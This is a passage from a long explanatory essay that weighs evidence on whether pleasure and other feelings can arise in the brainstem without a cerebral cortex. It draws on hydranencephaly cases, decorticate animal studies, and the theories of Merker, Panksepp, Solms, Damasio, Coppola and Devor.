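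According to Ing and colleagues, the scan showed glucose uptake in the boy's occipital and frontal lobes, which suggests working cortex. But Short and Kardan's abstract reports an "absence of gray matter activity" in both hemispheres. Both descriptions could be accurate if small remnants took up glucose and the rest of the space did not. Ing and colleagues don't mention the abstract's wording, so a reader of their essay would not guess that the main finding was missing activity.

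Even if their reading is right, the scan shows only that some tissue was alive. The brain's supporting cells also use glucose, so uptake doesn't prove that nerve cells were processing information, let alone that they made the boy feel anything. We also can't tell from one patient how common living remnants are.

A more useful study would scan a group of children twice, once while a parent talked to them and once in silence. If the remnants became more active when the children heard the voice, and the children with the most active remnants also smiled most, Ing and colleagues would have a much stronger case. The objection would be much weaker if children with inactive remnants smiled just as readily.

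### Why do the children hear better than they see?

Merker also has an argument that doesn't depend on examining the surviving cortex. Visual cortex often survives in hydranencephaly, while auditory cortex rarely does. If the surviving cortex were responsible for what the children perceive, they should see well and hear badly. But they usually hear well and see badly, and the caregivers in Aleman and Merker's survey reported the same difference.

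He explains the pattern by what survives below the cortex. The brainstem hearing pathway is intact up to and including the inferior colliculus, a midbrain structure that analyses sound and passes signals to the superior colliculus. The visual pathway can fail much earlier, at the optic nerve, because that nerve gets part of its blood from the anterior cerebral artery.

The damaged optic nerve explains these children's poor vision, so their poor vision doesn't show that the occipital remnant is useless. A child whose optic nerves don't work will see badly whether or not the visual cortex is healthy. The fair test would be to examine children with healthy optic nerves and surviving visual cortex. Such children may exist, since the condition of the optic nerve varies widely.

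The children's good hearing is better evidence. A child who turns towards a voice despite having no auditory cortex must be using some other part of the brain, most likely the intact brainstem. Other areas of cortex might still contribute if sound signals reach them by an unusual route.

A child could detect a parent's voice with the brainstem but enjoy it with a remnant of frontal cortex. This is plausible because Pavone and colleagues say that scans frequently show remnants in the orbitofrontal region. In rats, that region contains one of the sites where stimulation increases liking reactions. Strips of cortex along the midline might include part of the cingulate cortex, where Morales found another such site. Merker's comparison of hearing and vision cannot exclude a role for either region.

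Merker also replies that the children are missing most cortical areas, and with them the network of connections between distant areas that many theories treat as the basis of consciousness. A fragment at the back of the head can't replace that network. This challenges anyone who thinks consciousness requires widespread communication across the cortex. It is a weaker reply to someone who thinks a small area of cortex could support a simple feeling.

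Surgeons can remove leftover cortex from animals, so experiments can test its effect directly. According to Merker, Whishaw and Kolb found that male rats without a cortex mated no less successfully after also losing the hippocampus, an older part of the cortex important for memory. Joseph Huston and a colleague later found that rats could still learn to avoid something unpleasant after losing the whole telencephalon, which includes all of the cortex. These results make leftover cortex an unlikely explanation for the basic abilities of decorticate rats. There is no comparable experiment for human smiling and laughter.

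### Rewiring before birth

Surviving cortex might also take over functions it would not have had in a healthy brain. *Hemihydranencephaly* (Pavone, Nigro and colleagues, 2013) describes nine people who had lost nearly all the cortex of one hemisphere before birth. Some led almost normal lives, which the paper presents as an example of reorganisation in the womb.

The nine cases show how well a developing brain can compensate when it still has a whole hemisphere. Children with the two-sided form have only fragments of cortex. The cases make some reorganisation plausible in these children, but they can't show that a strip of occipital cortex could take over the functions of both hemispheres.

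Early rewiring could have occurred in the remaining cortex or in the brainstem, and the two have opposite implications. If the remaining cortex reorganised and now produces the child's pleasure, the children are not evidence of feeling without a cortex. If the brainstem developed differently because it never had a normal cortex above it, any pleasure the child feels would still arise without a cortex. That would show what a human brainstem can do, though the brainstem of a healthy adult may not work the same way.

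Ing and colleagues' argument requires the first possibility, or at least a remnant of cortex that contributes something essential. Their general point that young brains are adaptable fits the second equally well. Merker thinks neither is needed to explain the children's behaviour, because animals without a cortex behave in similar ways. He accepts that the midbrain can adapt, and cites experiments in which it changed how it combined information from different senses. In his reply to critics, he says that the brainstem might support consciousness after the cortex is lost, and "more specifically" after it is lost before birth. This is narrower than claiming that any human brainstem could do so at any age.

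### A girl with no working forebrain

The clearest way to rule out leftover cortex as an explanation is to find a child who had none. In 1926 the neurologist Gamper published a detailed account, with film, of a girl in his care who was born with anencephaly but smiled in a recognisably human way. His title calls her a *Mittelhirnwesen*, a "midbrain being". According to Merker, microscopic examination after her death showed that she had no nerve tissue above the thalamus and that even the thalamus wasn't working.

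There was no cortex, so neither leftover nor rewired cortex could have produced that smile. If Merker's account is accurate, the human brainstem can produce a smile, much as Steiner's newborns suggest that it can produce a pleased response to sugar.

Based on his theory, Merker expects that such a child would be conscious unless she had further complications, but the girl's smile doesn't confirm this. A midbrain might produce a smile without any pleasure, and healthy newborns smile in their sleep. In his summary, Merker doesn't say what made the girl smile or whether she smiled more at some people than at others. Repeated smiles at one familiar voice would be better evidence of enjoyment than a random smile, though they wouldn't prove it.

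It is also unclear how much of what Merker calls the upper brainstem she had, because he says only what was missing above the thalamus and that the thalamus had failed. If her hypothalamus was damaged too, her case would test what the midbrain can do without one of the parts Merker's theory relies on. One case nearly a century old can establish that a smile is possible in these conditions, but it can't support the argument about feeling on its own.

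### Why adults are different

An adult who loses most of the cortex on both sides usually ends up in a vegetative state. If the brainstem can support feeling, why don't these patients smile at their families?

If feeling requires a cortex, the livelier children must either have enough working cortex left or be reacting without feeling anything.

The other explanation is that an adult brainstem has worked with a cortex for years and stops functioning properly when the cortex suddenly stops sending signals. A child with hydranencephaly never has that loss, because the brainstem develops without signals from a normal cortex from the start. Merker favours this explanation, and Sprague's experiments on cats show that the basic idea is sound.

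There are simpler explanations for part of the difference. When an adult's heart stops, the lack of oxygen can injure the thalamus and brainstem as well as the cortex. A carotid blockage in the womb does more selective damage, because other arteries supply the brainstem. Some patients diagnosed as vegetative are also aware. Merker cites several studies that found awareness in such patients on closer examination, and says that doctors miss awareness more often than they wrongly diagnose it. But he doesn't say how much cortex those patients had, so they may not show that awareness is possible without a cortex.

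The two main explanations lead to different predictions about animals that lose their cortex as adults. If feeling requires a cortex, animals without one should feel nothing, whether they had it removed in infancy or adulthood. We can predict their behaviour from this only if we also assume that purposeful behaviour requires feeling, in which case adult decorticate animals should resemble vegetative patients.

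Rats that lose their cortex as adults don't become vegetative. Kolb and Whishaw found similar losses of ability after surgery in infancy and adulthood, and the rats remained active in both cases. Someone who thinks feeling requires a cortex can reply that the rats act purposefully without feeling anything. But if purposeful behaviour can occur without feeling, its absence in a vegetative patient is weaker evidence that the patient feels nothing. They could instead say that rats and people differ, but then the human patients aren't evidence about whether a rat needs a cortex to feel.

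If the brainstem comes to depend on the cortex by adulthood, animals operated on as adults should do worse than those operated on as newborns, especially in species whose cortex normally controls more of their behaviour. The adult group should also improve with time, and do better if surgeons remove the cortex in stages. The small effect of age in rats fits this explanation only if a rat's brainstem depends little on its cortex. Monkeys do show a large effect of age after losing the prefrontal cortex, but the tasks tested memory over a delay, so the results may be weak evidence about pleasure.

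A more decisive test would be to take an animal that became unresponsive after losing its cortex as an adult and restore the missing support, either by stimulating the midbrain or by reducing the inhibition acting on it. If the animal began to seek out companions and play again, the loss of the cortex must have disabled a system that can work without it. That would explain the unresponsiveness but would not show whether the animal enjoyed the company.

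## How could the brainstem produce feeling?

Behaviour alone cannot show whether an animal enjoys company, so it matters whether the brainstem could plausibly produce enjoyment. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, only a small minority of researchers who study the brain basis of human consciousness think it could. Most think the upper brainstem only enables consciousness by keeping the cortex awake, and produces no feeling itself. The minority view goes back to two doctors who operated on awake patients.

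### Penfield and Jasper's patients

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper treated severe epilepsy by removing pieces of cortex under local anaesthetic. The patients stayed awake and talked, so the surgeons could stimulate the exposed cortex to find essential areas and avoid removing them. Their 1954 book drew on 750 such operations. According to Merker, removing large areas of cortex never interrupted a patient's consciousness, even during the operation. Patients who had a whole hemisphere removed lost certain abilities and kinds of information but remained conscious.

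Penfield and Jasper also drew on evidence from seizures. Their electrical stimulation of the cortex sometimes set one off by accident, and over the years they saw every type except absence seizures, in which a person briefly goes blank. They never produced the complete electrical pattern of these seizures, which starts in both hemispheres at the same time. This timing suggested a source in the middle of the brain with equal links to each side. In cats, Jasper and another colleague could produce the pattern by stimulating the midline of the thalamus. Merker accepts that later research has qualified this account, but he says the claim that the upper brainstem is involved still holds.

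Penfield and Jasper proposed a "centrencephalic system" in the midbrain and parts of the thalamus, where signals from the whole cortex come together. They thought this system was central to consciousness and voluntary action. But they denied that it "functions by itself alone, independent of the cortex", and thought it normally worked by using different cortical areas.

Every patient kept a great deal of cortex, so the operations show only that none of the removed areas was indispensable. Consciousness could still depend on having some cortex, even if no single area is essential. People who cite the operations often go further. Solms and Panksepp, in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, conclude from them that all consciousness ultimately comes from the upper brainstem. The evidence that nothing had changed was also just the surgeon's impression, as *Neurophysiological mechanisms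 of implicit and explicit memory in the process of consciousness* notes. A patient who goes on talking is obviously conscious, but might not notice or mention that some part of experience had faded.

Penfield and Jasper's proposal implies that people should still be able to feel pleasure after losing any single area of cortex, but not after losing all of it. A child with no cortex who enjoyed music would therefore be evidence against this proposal, even though their work inspired the people who now argue that such a child is possible.

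### Merker's selection triangle

Merker keeps the idea of a central system but drops the requirement for a cortex. He thinks the system works with the cortex in an intact brain but can still function without it.

Merker's argument begins with control of the body. One part of the brain can be "higher" than another because it handles more sophisticated information, or because it has final control over what the animal does. He thinks the cortex is higher in the first sense but not always in the second. When someone tries to hold still and pain makes them move, a cruder mechanism has overridden the cortex.

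Merker also argues from anatomy. The nerve cells that directly drive muscles all lie in the midbrain or lower, so the forebrain can influence behaviour only through the narrow neck where the midbrain meets the thalamus and hypothalamus. The cortex handles enormous amounts of information at once, but a body can usually do only one thing at a time. Merker thinks the upper brainstem, which surrounds this neck, makes the final choice of action.

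The anatomy alone doesn't show that the upper brainstem chooses what an animal does. Merker points out that some fibres from the motor cortex run straight to the cells that drive the muscles. Other signals may pass through the upper brainstem without any choice being made there. He needs a further reason to think the choosing happens there, and he offers one in what he calls the "selection triangle".

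An animal deciding what to do next has to settle which need is most pressing, which object to go for and which movement to make, and each answer depends on the others. Suppose a rat is thirsty and slightly hungry, with food one step away and water on the far side of an open floor. Its thirst favours the water, but the food may be the better choice because it is so close. If the rat were already halfway across the floor, the water would be better. A brain that settled each question separately would often choose a bad combination, so it would help to bring the questions together and let each affect the others before the rat moves.

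Combining information about the body, its surroundings and its needs is difficult because the information comes in different forms. The position of a limb is a different kind of signal from a patch of light on the retina, and every eye movement shifts the whole image. Merker proposes that the brain solves this problem by simulating a body inside a surrounding world, correcting for the body's own movements and letting needs bias the choice between targets. He believes that to be conscious is to occupy this simulation, with a point of view that seems to lie behind the bridge of the nose.

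He locates the basic version in the roof of the midbrain. The superior colliculus contains maps of the space around the animal, which supply the targets. The maps are stacked in layers, so that a sight and a sound from the same direction activate matching places. The basal ganglia send information about possible actions to the middle layers of the colliculus through a midbrain structure called the substantia nigra. Information about needs comes from the hypothalamus, partly through the periaqueductal gray, which lies just beneath the colliculus and connects closely with its deepest layers. This system can then turn the eyes, head and body towards the target the animal has chosen.

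Merker uses breathing to show how something enters consciousness. The brainstem normally adjusts breathing without our noticing, but if the levels of gas in the blood go badly wrong, we feel a panic of suffocation. He argues that this is because breathing faster may no longer be enough. Someone with a blocked airway, or at the bottom of a pit full of carbon dioxide, has to clear the airway or climb out. The state of the blood then matters to the choice of target and action, so in his account it enters the simulation as a powerful feeling.

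The breathing example is good evidence that intense feeling can serve a very simple function, but much weaker evidence of where the feeling arises. If the alarm signal travelled up to the cortex and became conscious there, we would still notice our breathing only in an emergency.

#### Why Merker thinks size doesn't matter

Some jellyfish steer themselves using a simple net of nerve cells. Merker sees no reason to think they feel anything, because the net lacks an arrangement that brings needs, targets and actions together. He thinks adding more cells of the same kind would never make the jellyfish conscious, but that an animal with a small brain could be conscious if it had that arrangement.

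He also thinks the arrangement is old. All vertebrates share the same basic brain plan, and he argues that its core evolved when their ancestors developed mobile, image-forming eyes. The cortex expanded much later and gave the older system richer material. "Everything that makes our world rich is a gift of the cortex", he told Scientific American. If he's right, a decorticate rat's pleasure might be vivid but would lack most of the detail and associations that a cortex adds.

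#### Testing Merker's theory

Merker predicts that one conscious content can't replace another unless the system centred on the colliculus is involved, even if the eyes don't move. Researchers could test this by showing people an ambiguous picture and recording activity in the midbrain as their experience of it switches. Repeated switches with no change in that system would be strong evidence against his prediction. A change would be weaker evidence for it, since the colliculus also helps to direct attention.

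Experiments that damage parts of the system pose a problem for the theory. Monkeys without a superior colliculus can still move their eyes to targets, although their movements are less varied and they are hard to distract. Rats with damage to the zona incerta, a small region that Merker suggests may settle the competition between options, show no obvious problems. Merker compares the brain to a well-organised army, which can carry on after losing its commander.

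That is a reasonable account of a control system with several layers. But if an animal behaves almost normally without the proposed centre of consciousness, either it is still conscious or its behaviour is a poor guide to whether it is. If behaviour is a poor guide, that would undermine the case for feeling in decorticate animals, which also relies on behaviour. Merker can reply that his system has several parts and that damage to one leaves the others working. He would then need to say how much of the system an animal can lose before feeling stops.

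On Merker's theory, feelings are the part of the brain's motivational activity that bears on what to do next. Pleasure would presumably make an animal approach something or continue what it is doing. A decorticate rat that seeks out a playmate should therefore be able to enjoy the game. Pleasure that bears on no choice should stay unconscious, but quiet contentment after a meal seems to be conscious without bearing on any choice. Merker could reply that contentment encourages a person to stay put, but if every pleasure can be linked to some possible action, the theory rules out very little.

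### Panksepp's basic emotions

Merker's theory gives needs a role in decisions but doesn't explain in much detail why play feels different from fear. Panksepp proposed that mammals inherit seven emotional systems, whose names he wrote in capitals to distinguish them from the ordinary words: SEEKING, LUST, FEAR, RAGE, PANIC/GRIEF, CARE and PLAY. He called the emotions they generate "primary-process" because they exist before learning and thought elaborate them. For example, a rat has to learn which places are dangerous, but it doesn't have to learn to feel afraid.

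According to Coppola, Panksepp thought these feelings let an animal know how it is doing in matters that affect its survival, such as whether it is hungry or full. They can also help the animal learn, because it can repeat whatever led to a good feeling and avoid whatever led to a bad one.

Panksepp's main argument for real feeling relies on electrical stimulation. Current at some subcortical sites makes an animal attack, flee or explore in a natural and coordinated way. Merker adds that stimulating the midbrain and the region just above it produces the most complete behaviour, while sites further up or down tend to produce fragments of behaviour. Experimenters can then test whether the animal cares about the current. Animals will work to switch on stimulation at some of these sites and to switch it off at others. They also return to places where they received stimulation they would work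 to switch on, and avoid places where they received stimulation they would work to switch off.

Panksepp concluded that the circuits produce a feeling as well as a behaviour. Animals avoid the stimulation afterwards, which is better evidence for this than an angry face. If the current only moved the muscles that display rage, the animal would have no reason to avoid it. The avoidance shows that the current has some value for the animal, good or bad, which the term "sham rage" makes easy to overlook.

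But an animal can value something without feeling anything, and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking makes this objection especially serious for pleasure. A rat that presses a lever to activate its SEEKING system may be pursuing something it doesn't enjoy. PLAY is a more promising candidate for pleasure, but an animal could return to the place where it was stimulated out of wanting alone.

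Another drawback of stimulating an intact animal is that the current could affect the cortex indirectly. Coppola mentions people who reported severe depression when doctors stimulated a site in the substantia nigra, intense pleasure from the nucleus accumbens and complex negative emotions from the hypothalamus. Critics of the subcortical view told Scientific American that such feelings could come from activity that the stimulation sets off higher in the brain. In Huston and Borbély's thalamic rats, the current still acted as a reward without a cortex. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't show that the rats felt the reward.

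A better test of Panksepp's view would be to stimulate the play region of the periaqueductal gray in decorticate rats and see whether they returned to the place where they were stimulated. He would expect them to. If they played but showed no preference for the place, that would suggest that the brainstem can produce the movements of play without making them rewarding. The most damaging result would be if stimulation reliably made people laugh and ask for more while they insisted that they felt nothing, because reward and emotional behaviour would then no longer be good evidence of feeling, even together.

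### Solms, Friston and free energy

Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, try to derive feeling from what any living thing has to do to stay alive. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, developed a mathematical account of how organisms keep themselves within the limits they can survive. Solms combined it with Panksepp's account of the emotions and Merker's account of the midbrain.

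The central quantity is free energy, which measures how badly a system's model of the world fits the signals it receives. Let *o* stand for the signals and *s* for the possible states of the world or body that might have caused them. The system has a model, *p*, of how likely different states and signals are. It also has a current belief, *q*(*s*), about which state it is in. In the standard form, free energy is:

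*F* = *D*[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)] − ln *p*(*o*)

The first term is the gap between the system's current belief and the best belief its model allows, given the signals. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. The second term, −ln *p*(*o*), is called surprise, and it is large when the model gives those signals a low probability. Since the gap is never negative, free energy is always at least as large as surprise. A system that keeps its free energy low therefore avoids surprising signals. It can lower its free energy by revising its belief or by acting to change the signals.

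"Surprise" here means how improbable a state is under a model of the living body, and it doesn't require anyone to feel surprised. The model assigns high probability to states in which the body can survive, so dangerous overheating counts as surprising however often it happens. An overheated animal can reduce its free energy by moving into the shade.

**Precision** is how much confidence the system places in a signal. Mathematically, it is the inverse of the signal's expected variance. For one signal with normally distributed errors, and leaving out a constant, free energy becomes:

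*F* = ½(Π*e*² − ln Π)

Here *e* is the prediction error, the difference between the expected and actual signal, and Π is its precision. Suppose a body expects a temperature of 37 degrees and its sensors report 39, so the error is 2. If precision is 4, meaning that the system trusts the signal a great deal, free energy is about 7.3. If precision is only ¼, it falls to about 1.2, the lowest possible value for that error. Distrusting the thermometer makes the numbers look better but leaves the animal just as hot. If the animal instead cools down until the error is half a degree, free energy falls to about −0.2 even with a precision of 4. (The value can be negative because of the missing constant, and only the differences matter.)

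Precision also lets the brain prioritise its needs. An animal may be hungry, tired and frightened at once, and Ing and colleagues explain that in Solms's theory these needs cannot be combined into a single score, because plenty of sleep doesn't make up for having no food. The brain therefore has to keep the needs distinct while deciding which should guide behaviour. Solms thinks it does so by giving each need its own quality of feeling, so that hunger feels different from fear. Closer to Truth's *Solms’s Affect as the Hidden Spring of Consciousness* says he concludes that consciousness is the adjustment of precision, or "felt uncertainty".

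#### From the mathematics to feeling

The formulas contain no term for feeling. They describe how a system could weigh errors and choose what to correct, and a system could do this without being conscious. Solms and Friston must also claim that, in the right kind of system, the process is felt. In their abstract, they present the theory as giving "sufficient conditions for attributing feeling to being", but the mathematics can't establish that those conditions are sufficient.

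Solms discusses the theory in terms of dual-aspect monism, roughly the view that mind and brain are two aspects of one thing. In his view, the statistical process looks like brain activity from outside and is a feeling from inside, so the feeling is not something extra that the process causes. He compares mind and brain to thunder and lightning, and argues that neither produces the other because both are appearances of the same electrical event.

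This may be true, but the comparison doesn't help us identify which processes involve experience. Someone who located consciousness in the cortex could make the same comparison for cortical activity. Solms criticises rival theories by asking why the internet isn't conscious, given how much information it integrates. His own theory faces a similar question about bacteria, which also keep themselves within survivable limits. He answers that feeling appears only when an organism has many different needs that compete in changing circumstances. This restriction has some appeal, because an animal with a single need would have nothing to prioritise, but it is an additional assumption.

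Solms also argues that researchers made consciousness harder to explain by concentrating on vision. People can see without knowing it, as some patients with damage to the visual cortex do, but Solms thinks a feeling nobody feels is a contradiction. He's right about what the word "feeling" means, but that doesn't settle whether a decorticate rat has feelings or only unconscious signals with the same function.

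If the theory is right, a growing need should feel bad and satisfying it should feel good, so pleasure should rise and fall with the brain's estimate of how well its needs are being met. Opioids in the nucleus accumbens pose a problem because they increase a rat's liking reactions to sugar without giving it more sugar. Solms could reply that the drug makes the brain overestimate how well the need is being met. To test that reply, researchers would need to measure the estimate separately from the liking reaction. If liking rose while the estimate stayed the same or fell, and people given a similar drug said they were enjoying themselves more, that would be evidence against the theory.

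### Damasio and the body

The neurologist Antonio Damasio also starts from an organism's efforts to keep itself alive, but he gives the cortex a larger role than Solms does. Ing and colleagues compare their 2021 books. Damasio thinks of a feeling as an interaction between the brain and the rest of the body. Through feelings, he thinks, the mind learns what state the body is in, and feeling is also what makes the mind belong to someone. He therefore thinks philosophers are wrong to ask how the *brain* produces experience, because the rest of the body helps produce it.

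In his account, consciousness has two ingredients. One is imagery, such as sights and sounds, which he places in the cortex at the back and sides of the brain. The other is a sense that the images belong to oneself, which comes from feeling. Feelings depend on signals from the body, groups of cells in the brainstem, and two areas of cortex, the insula and the anterior cingulate. So the brainstem is essential to the conscious mind but not enough to produce it.

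Damasio's earlier work emphasises the lower parts of this system. Coppola cites a study by Parvizi and Damasio of patients who had lost consciousness and whose only detectable damage was in the brainstem, on both sides of the pons and sometimes extending into the midbrain. Damasio and Gil Carvalho have proposed that feelings first appeared before the cortex evolved, and that the cortex later re-mapped them in finer detail. This re-mapping would connect a simple feeling with memories, expectations and other people.

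These two parts of Damasio's work lead to different expectations about a child with no cortex. The child might feel comfort or pleasure if feelings existed before the cortex did, but would lack the images that pleasure accompanies if consciousness requires cortical images. Damasio might say that the child had feelings without a fully conscious mind. But Ing and colleagues report that he regards feelings as conscious, so he would need to explain how the child could have conscious feelings without the images he says consciousness requires.

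His emphasis on the body is easier to test. If pleasure depends on signals from the body, changing or blocking those signals should change the pleasure, even when the taste or touch stays the same. It would be evidence against him if a person whose brain received almost no information from the body still enjoyed things as much as before. The roles of the insula and anterior cingulate can also be tested. Coppola cites a report that destroying the insula did not seem to abolish experience, and basic pleasures seem to survive surgery on the cingulate. These findings count against the claim that either area is necessary for all feeling, though both could still make human feelings richer.

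### Coppola's review of the evidence

The theories above rest on evidence selected to support them. In his review, posted as a preprint in 2023 and published in *Neuroscience & Biobehavioral Reviews* in 2025, Coppola looks at several kinds of evidence and asks which parts of the brain are enough for any experience at all. He begins with brain scans. Activity in the cortex, subcortex and cerebellum all differs between conscious and unconscious people, but a scan can't show which differences produce consciousness and which result from it.

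One analysis he cites covers 1,537 stimulations of the cortex in 67 patients. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex or the inner surface at the back of the brain seldom changed what a patient experienced, although leading theories of consciousness feature those regions. Stimulating sensory areas more easily produced reports of a change. Stimulation deep in the brain had the most extreme emotional effects.

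People who lose parts of the cortex often experience the world very differently, but they still have experiences, whereas damage to the brainstem can cause a coma. Medical textbooks list destruction of the cortex on both sides as a cause of coma, but Coppola points out that this destruction usually has metabolic or toxic causes, which may also harm deeper regions.

Coppola also describes a three-year-old girl with hydranencephaly who, according to the doctors who examined her scans, had no cerebral cortex left. A clinician who saw her told Coppola that she "definitely felt emotions". She was still alive in 2019, and her doctors said she recognised her mother's voice, cried, laughed and played with her mother in a way that seemed partly intentional. If the scans were accurate, surviving cortex can't explain her behaviour, but scans are less reliable than an examination of the tissue. Much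 of what Coppola reports also comes from personal communication rather than blinded or systematic tests.

In another case, a 32-year-old woman with hydranencephaly groaned and showed facial expressions of joy when she heard music, yet she was diagnosed as being in a persistent vegetative state. The published report gave a general theory as the reason: "in absence of cerebral hemispheres there can be no consciousness".

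#### Missing joy after adult surgery

Coppola's most important finding about pleasure is that expressions of joy "are mostly reported to be abolished" in animals that lose their cortex as adults. These animals still show fear, anger and restlessness. They also eat, have sex and learn, and some seek human company. If joy requires a cortex but fear and anger do not, the brainstem might be able to support suffering without supporting pleasure.

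The few experiments on monkeys suggest the same thing, but they are very hard to interpret. In 1914 Karplus and Kreidl described seven monkeys that survived for more than a day after surgeons removed one hemisphere and then the other. Some made sounds that the experimenters took to be cries of pain. One moved around its cage and called much as healthy monkeys do, but with a striking lack of facial expression. Only one of the seven recovered most of its functions, and some still had small pieces of cortex. In a later experiment, two macaques lost their neocortex as adults, and one could walk afterward. Coppola notes that the monkeys didn't have a chance to recover fully in either experiment.

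Weakness, illness or damage to facial control could explain why these animals didn't look happy. Adult animals may also have needed more time to adapt. Rats decorticated as newborns do play, so joyful behaviour in mammals probably doesn't always require a cortex. Researchers could test whether the capacity for pleasure is lost, or only its expression, by decorticating adult rats and measuring how often they start play fights and how strongly they show liking reactions to sugar. If the rats were as frightened by a threat as intact rats but neither played nor showed liking reactions, that would be good evidence that positive affect depends more on the cortex than fear does.

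Coppola himself suggests that basic feelings arise in the subcortex, and that thought, self-reflection and other complex kinds of consciousness depend on both these feelings and the cortex. This predicts that an animal without a cortex could feel simple pleasure but not, for instance, pride. The missing joy counts against the prediction about pleasure unless one of the other explanations is right. *When does consciousness arise* (2026) adds that, because the relevant subcortical structures mature early, a fetus might begin to have simple feelings in the last third of pregnancy, well before its cortex matures.

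### Devor's brainstem theory

Marshall Devor, who studies pain at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes the strongest claims for the brainstem. Stimulating a sensory area of the cortex usually produces a matching experience, such as a flash of light when the area is visual. Baron and Devor (2022) argue in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* that pain is different, because stimulating the cortex almost never hurts and epileptic seizures are rarely painful. Devor (2007) also says in *Pain, cortex, and consciousness* that damage to the cortex doesn't eliminate pain.

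Minert and Devor offer an evolutionary explanation in *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (2025). Recognising a face requires the cortex to extract a lot of information from the image, but a harmful touch needs very little analysis because the message to fight or flee is already available at the first connection in the central nervous system. They propose that consciousness began with pain in a simple subcortical circuit, and that the cortex later began sending its more complex results to the same circuit.

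Devor and two colleagues suggest in *Searching in the wrong place* that the cortex feeds a "consciousness generator", which may lie in the brainstem. On that view, even a sight becomes conscious only once the cortex has passed it down to the generator. They call the generator "still-enigmatic", and their theory doesn't explain how it works. Merker at least describes what his midbrain system does and why that might amount to a point of view.

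*Brainstem Theory of Consciousness*, which Devor and colleagues published in August 2026, brings these arguments together. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, the theory holds that the brainstem generates raw feeling and the cortex refines it. The evidence includes the distress people feel when doctors stimulate the periaqueductal gray, and the comas that follow very small brainstem injuries. The summary also describes children with hydranencephaly as completely lacking functional hemispheres, which is too strong, since most of them keep remnants.

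If stimulating a region of the cortex causes no pain, that is weak evidence that the region has nothing to do with pain. Pain might depend on a pattern of activity spread across the cortex that no small electrode can reproduce. Coppola's evidence gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, because stimulating several regions of the cortex rarely produces any experience at all.

Devor's group has more direct evidence that a small part of the brainstem controls consciousness. *From molecule to oblivion* (Baron and Devor, 2023) describes a site called the mesopontine tegmental anesthesia area. Tiny injections of certain anaesthetics there quickly make an animal lose consciousness, and Baron and Devor report no other site where this happens. Destroying the area makes the animal relatively insensitive to the same drugs in its bloodstream. *Loss-of-consciousness* (Ibraheem, Vaso and colleagues,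 2025) notes that the damage also affects natural losses of consciousness, such as sleep.

This is impressive evidence that the area works as a switch for consciousness, and it counts against the idea that these anaesthetics have to act directly on the whole cortex to make an animal unconscious. But a switch can turn off something that is happening elsewhere, and Baron and Devor describe pathways from the area to distant targets.

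The theory is mainly about pain, so it must be extended to cover pleasure. It fits the pleasure of sugar fairly well, because a decerebrate rat can accept sugar and reject quinine without its forebrain. The pleasures of music and friendship are harder to explain because they depend on recognising complicated patterns. Devor could say that the cortex recognises the tune and the brainstem makes it enjoyable. He would then expect stimulating deep brain regions to produce intense pleasure much more reliably than stimulating the cortex.

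The rat experiments only partly fit this account. Stimulating sites in the orbitofrontal, insular and cingulate cortex increases liking reactions to sugar, so pleasure may not follow the pattern that Devor treats as important evidence about pain. He could reply that these sites act through the subcortex. Repeating the stimulation while silencing the subcortical hotspots would test this. If stimulation still increased liking reactions, his account of pain would be harder to extend to pleasure. If it no longer did, that would be evidence that the cortex influences the reaction by acting through the subcortex, though it would not show whether the rat enjoyed the sugar.

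## Could these reactions occur with nothing felt?

Some people with brain damage respond correctly to things they insist they can't see. A decorticate rat might likewise lick its lips at sugar without enjoying it. This is a serious objection to the brainstem theories because it is consistent with everything the animals and children do, and its evidence comes from people who can describe their experience.

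### Seeing without knowing it

Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Patients report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can tell shapes and movements apart there and even sort faces by emotional expression, as Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues explain in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (2025). Similar conditions exist in hearing and smell.

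Perhaps these patients see dimly and are reluctant to say so. Researchers have two ways to check. One compares two tasks. In the first, a target appears in one of two time intervals and the patient has to say which. In the second, there is a single interval and the patient says whether it contained a target. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, scores performance with a number called *d*′, which is meant to measure how well people detect the target regardless of how readily they say "yes". For ordinary vision, the theory predicts:

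*d*′(two intervals) = √2 × *d*′(yes or no)

Someone who scores 1 on the yes-or-no task should score about 1.4 when choosing between intervals. People with blindsight do much worse on the yes-or-no task than their score on the interval task predicts. Caution about saying "yes" shouldn't cause this gap, but a standard for saying it that shifts from trial to trial might.

In the second check, patients bet on their answers. A patient known as G.Y. got 75 percent of his answers right on one visual task, but his bets didn't match which answers were right, so he apparently couldn't tell when he was right.

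Michel, one of Freeman's co-authors, argues from blindsight that visual signals first sweep through the brain without producing awareness, and that people report seeing something only once feedback loops start up within the cortex. On his account, much behaviour occurs without this feedback. He told Scientific American that "consciousness is just the tip of the iceberg". The children with hydranencephaly might therefore react to a voice as G.Y. reacted to a shape, without being aware of it.

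Blindsight shows that an appropriate response isn't proof of experience, but it is weaker evidence that a brain without any cortex experiences nothing. G.Y. had lost only part of his cortex and was still conscious of much else. Sprague's experiments on cats also showed that damage to the visual cortex can disable the superior colliculus, so a patient's blindness might be partly due to a midbrain that isn't working normally.

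People with blindsight do best when an experimenter makes them choose, whereas decorticate rats start play fights and some of the children kick at trinkets without prompting. This difference weakens the comparison, but it doesn't refute Michel, since unconscious processes might also start actions.

Experimenters could give decorticate rats something like G.Y.'s betting test, such as the "escape" option that researchers have given monkeys to let them avoid a difficult visual decision. If the rats escaped mainly on trials they would have got wrong, as intact rats might, they would have an ability that G.Y. lacked. We would learn less from failure, because a rat could enjoy sugar and still be unable to judge its own accuracy.

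### Why most theories place experience in the cortex

Three families of theories support Michel's side, each for a different reason:

- **Global workspace theory** holds that information becomes conscious when it spreads through a network, mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, that makes it available for memory, decisions and speech. The spread begins with a sudden surge of activity called "ignition". On this view, a rat without the network could react to sugar, but the taste would never become conscious.
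- **Recurrent processing theory** requires signals to flow back from higher sensory areas to lower ones. The main example is the visual cortex. The theory leaves room for feedback between the thalamus and the cortex to play a supporting role, but it gives no clear answer on whether activity in the early sensory areas is enough.
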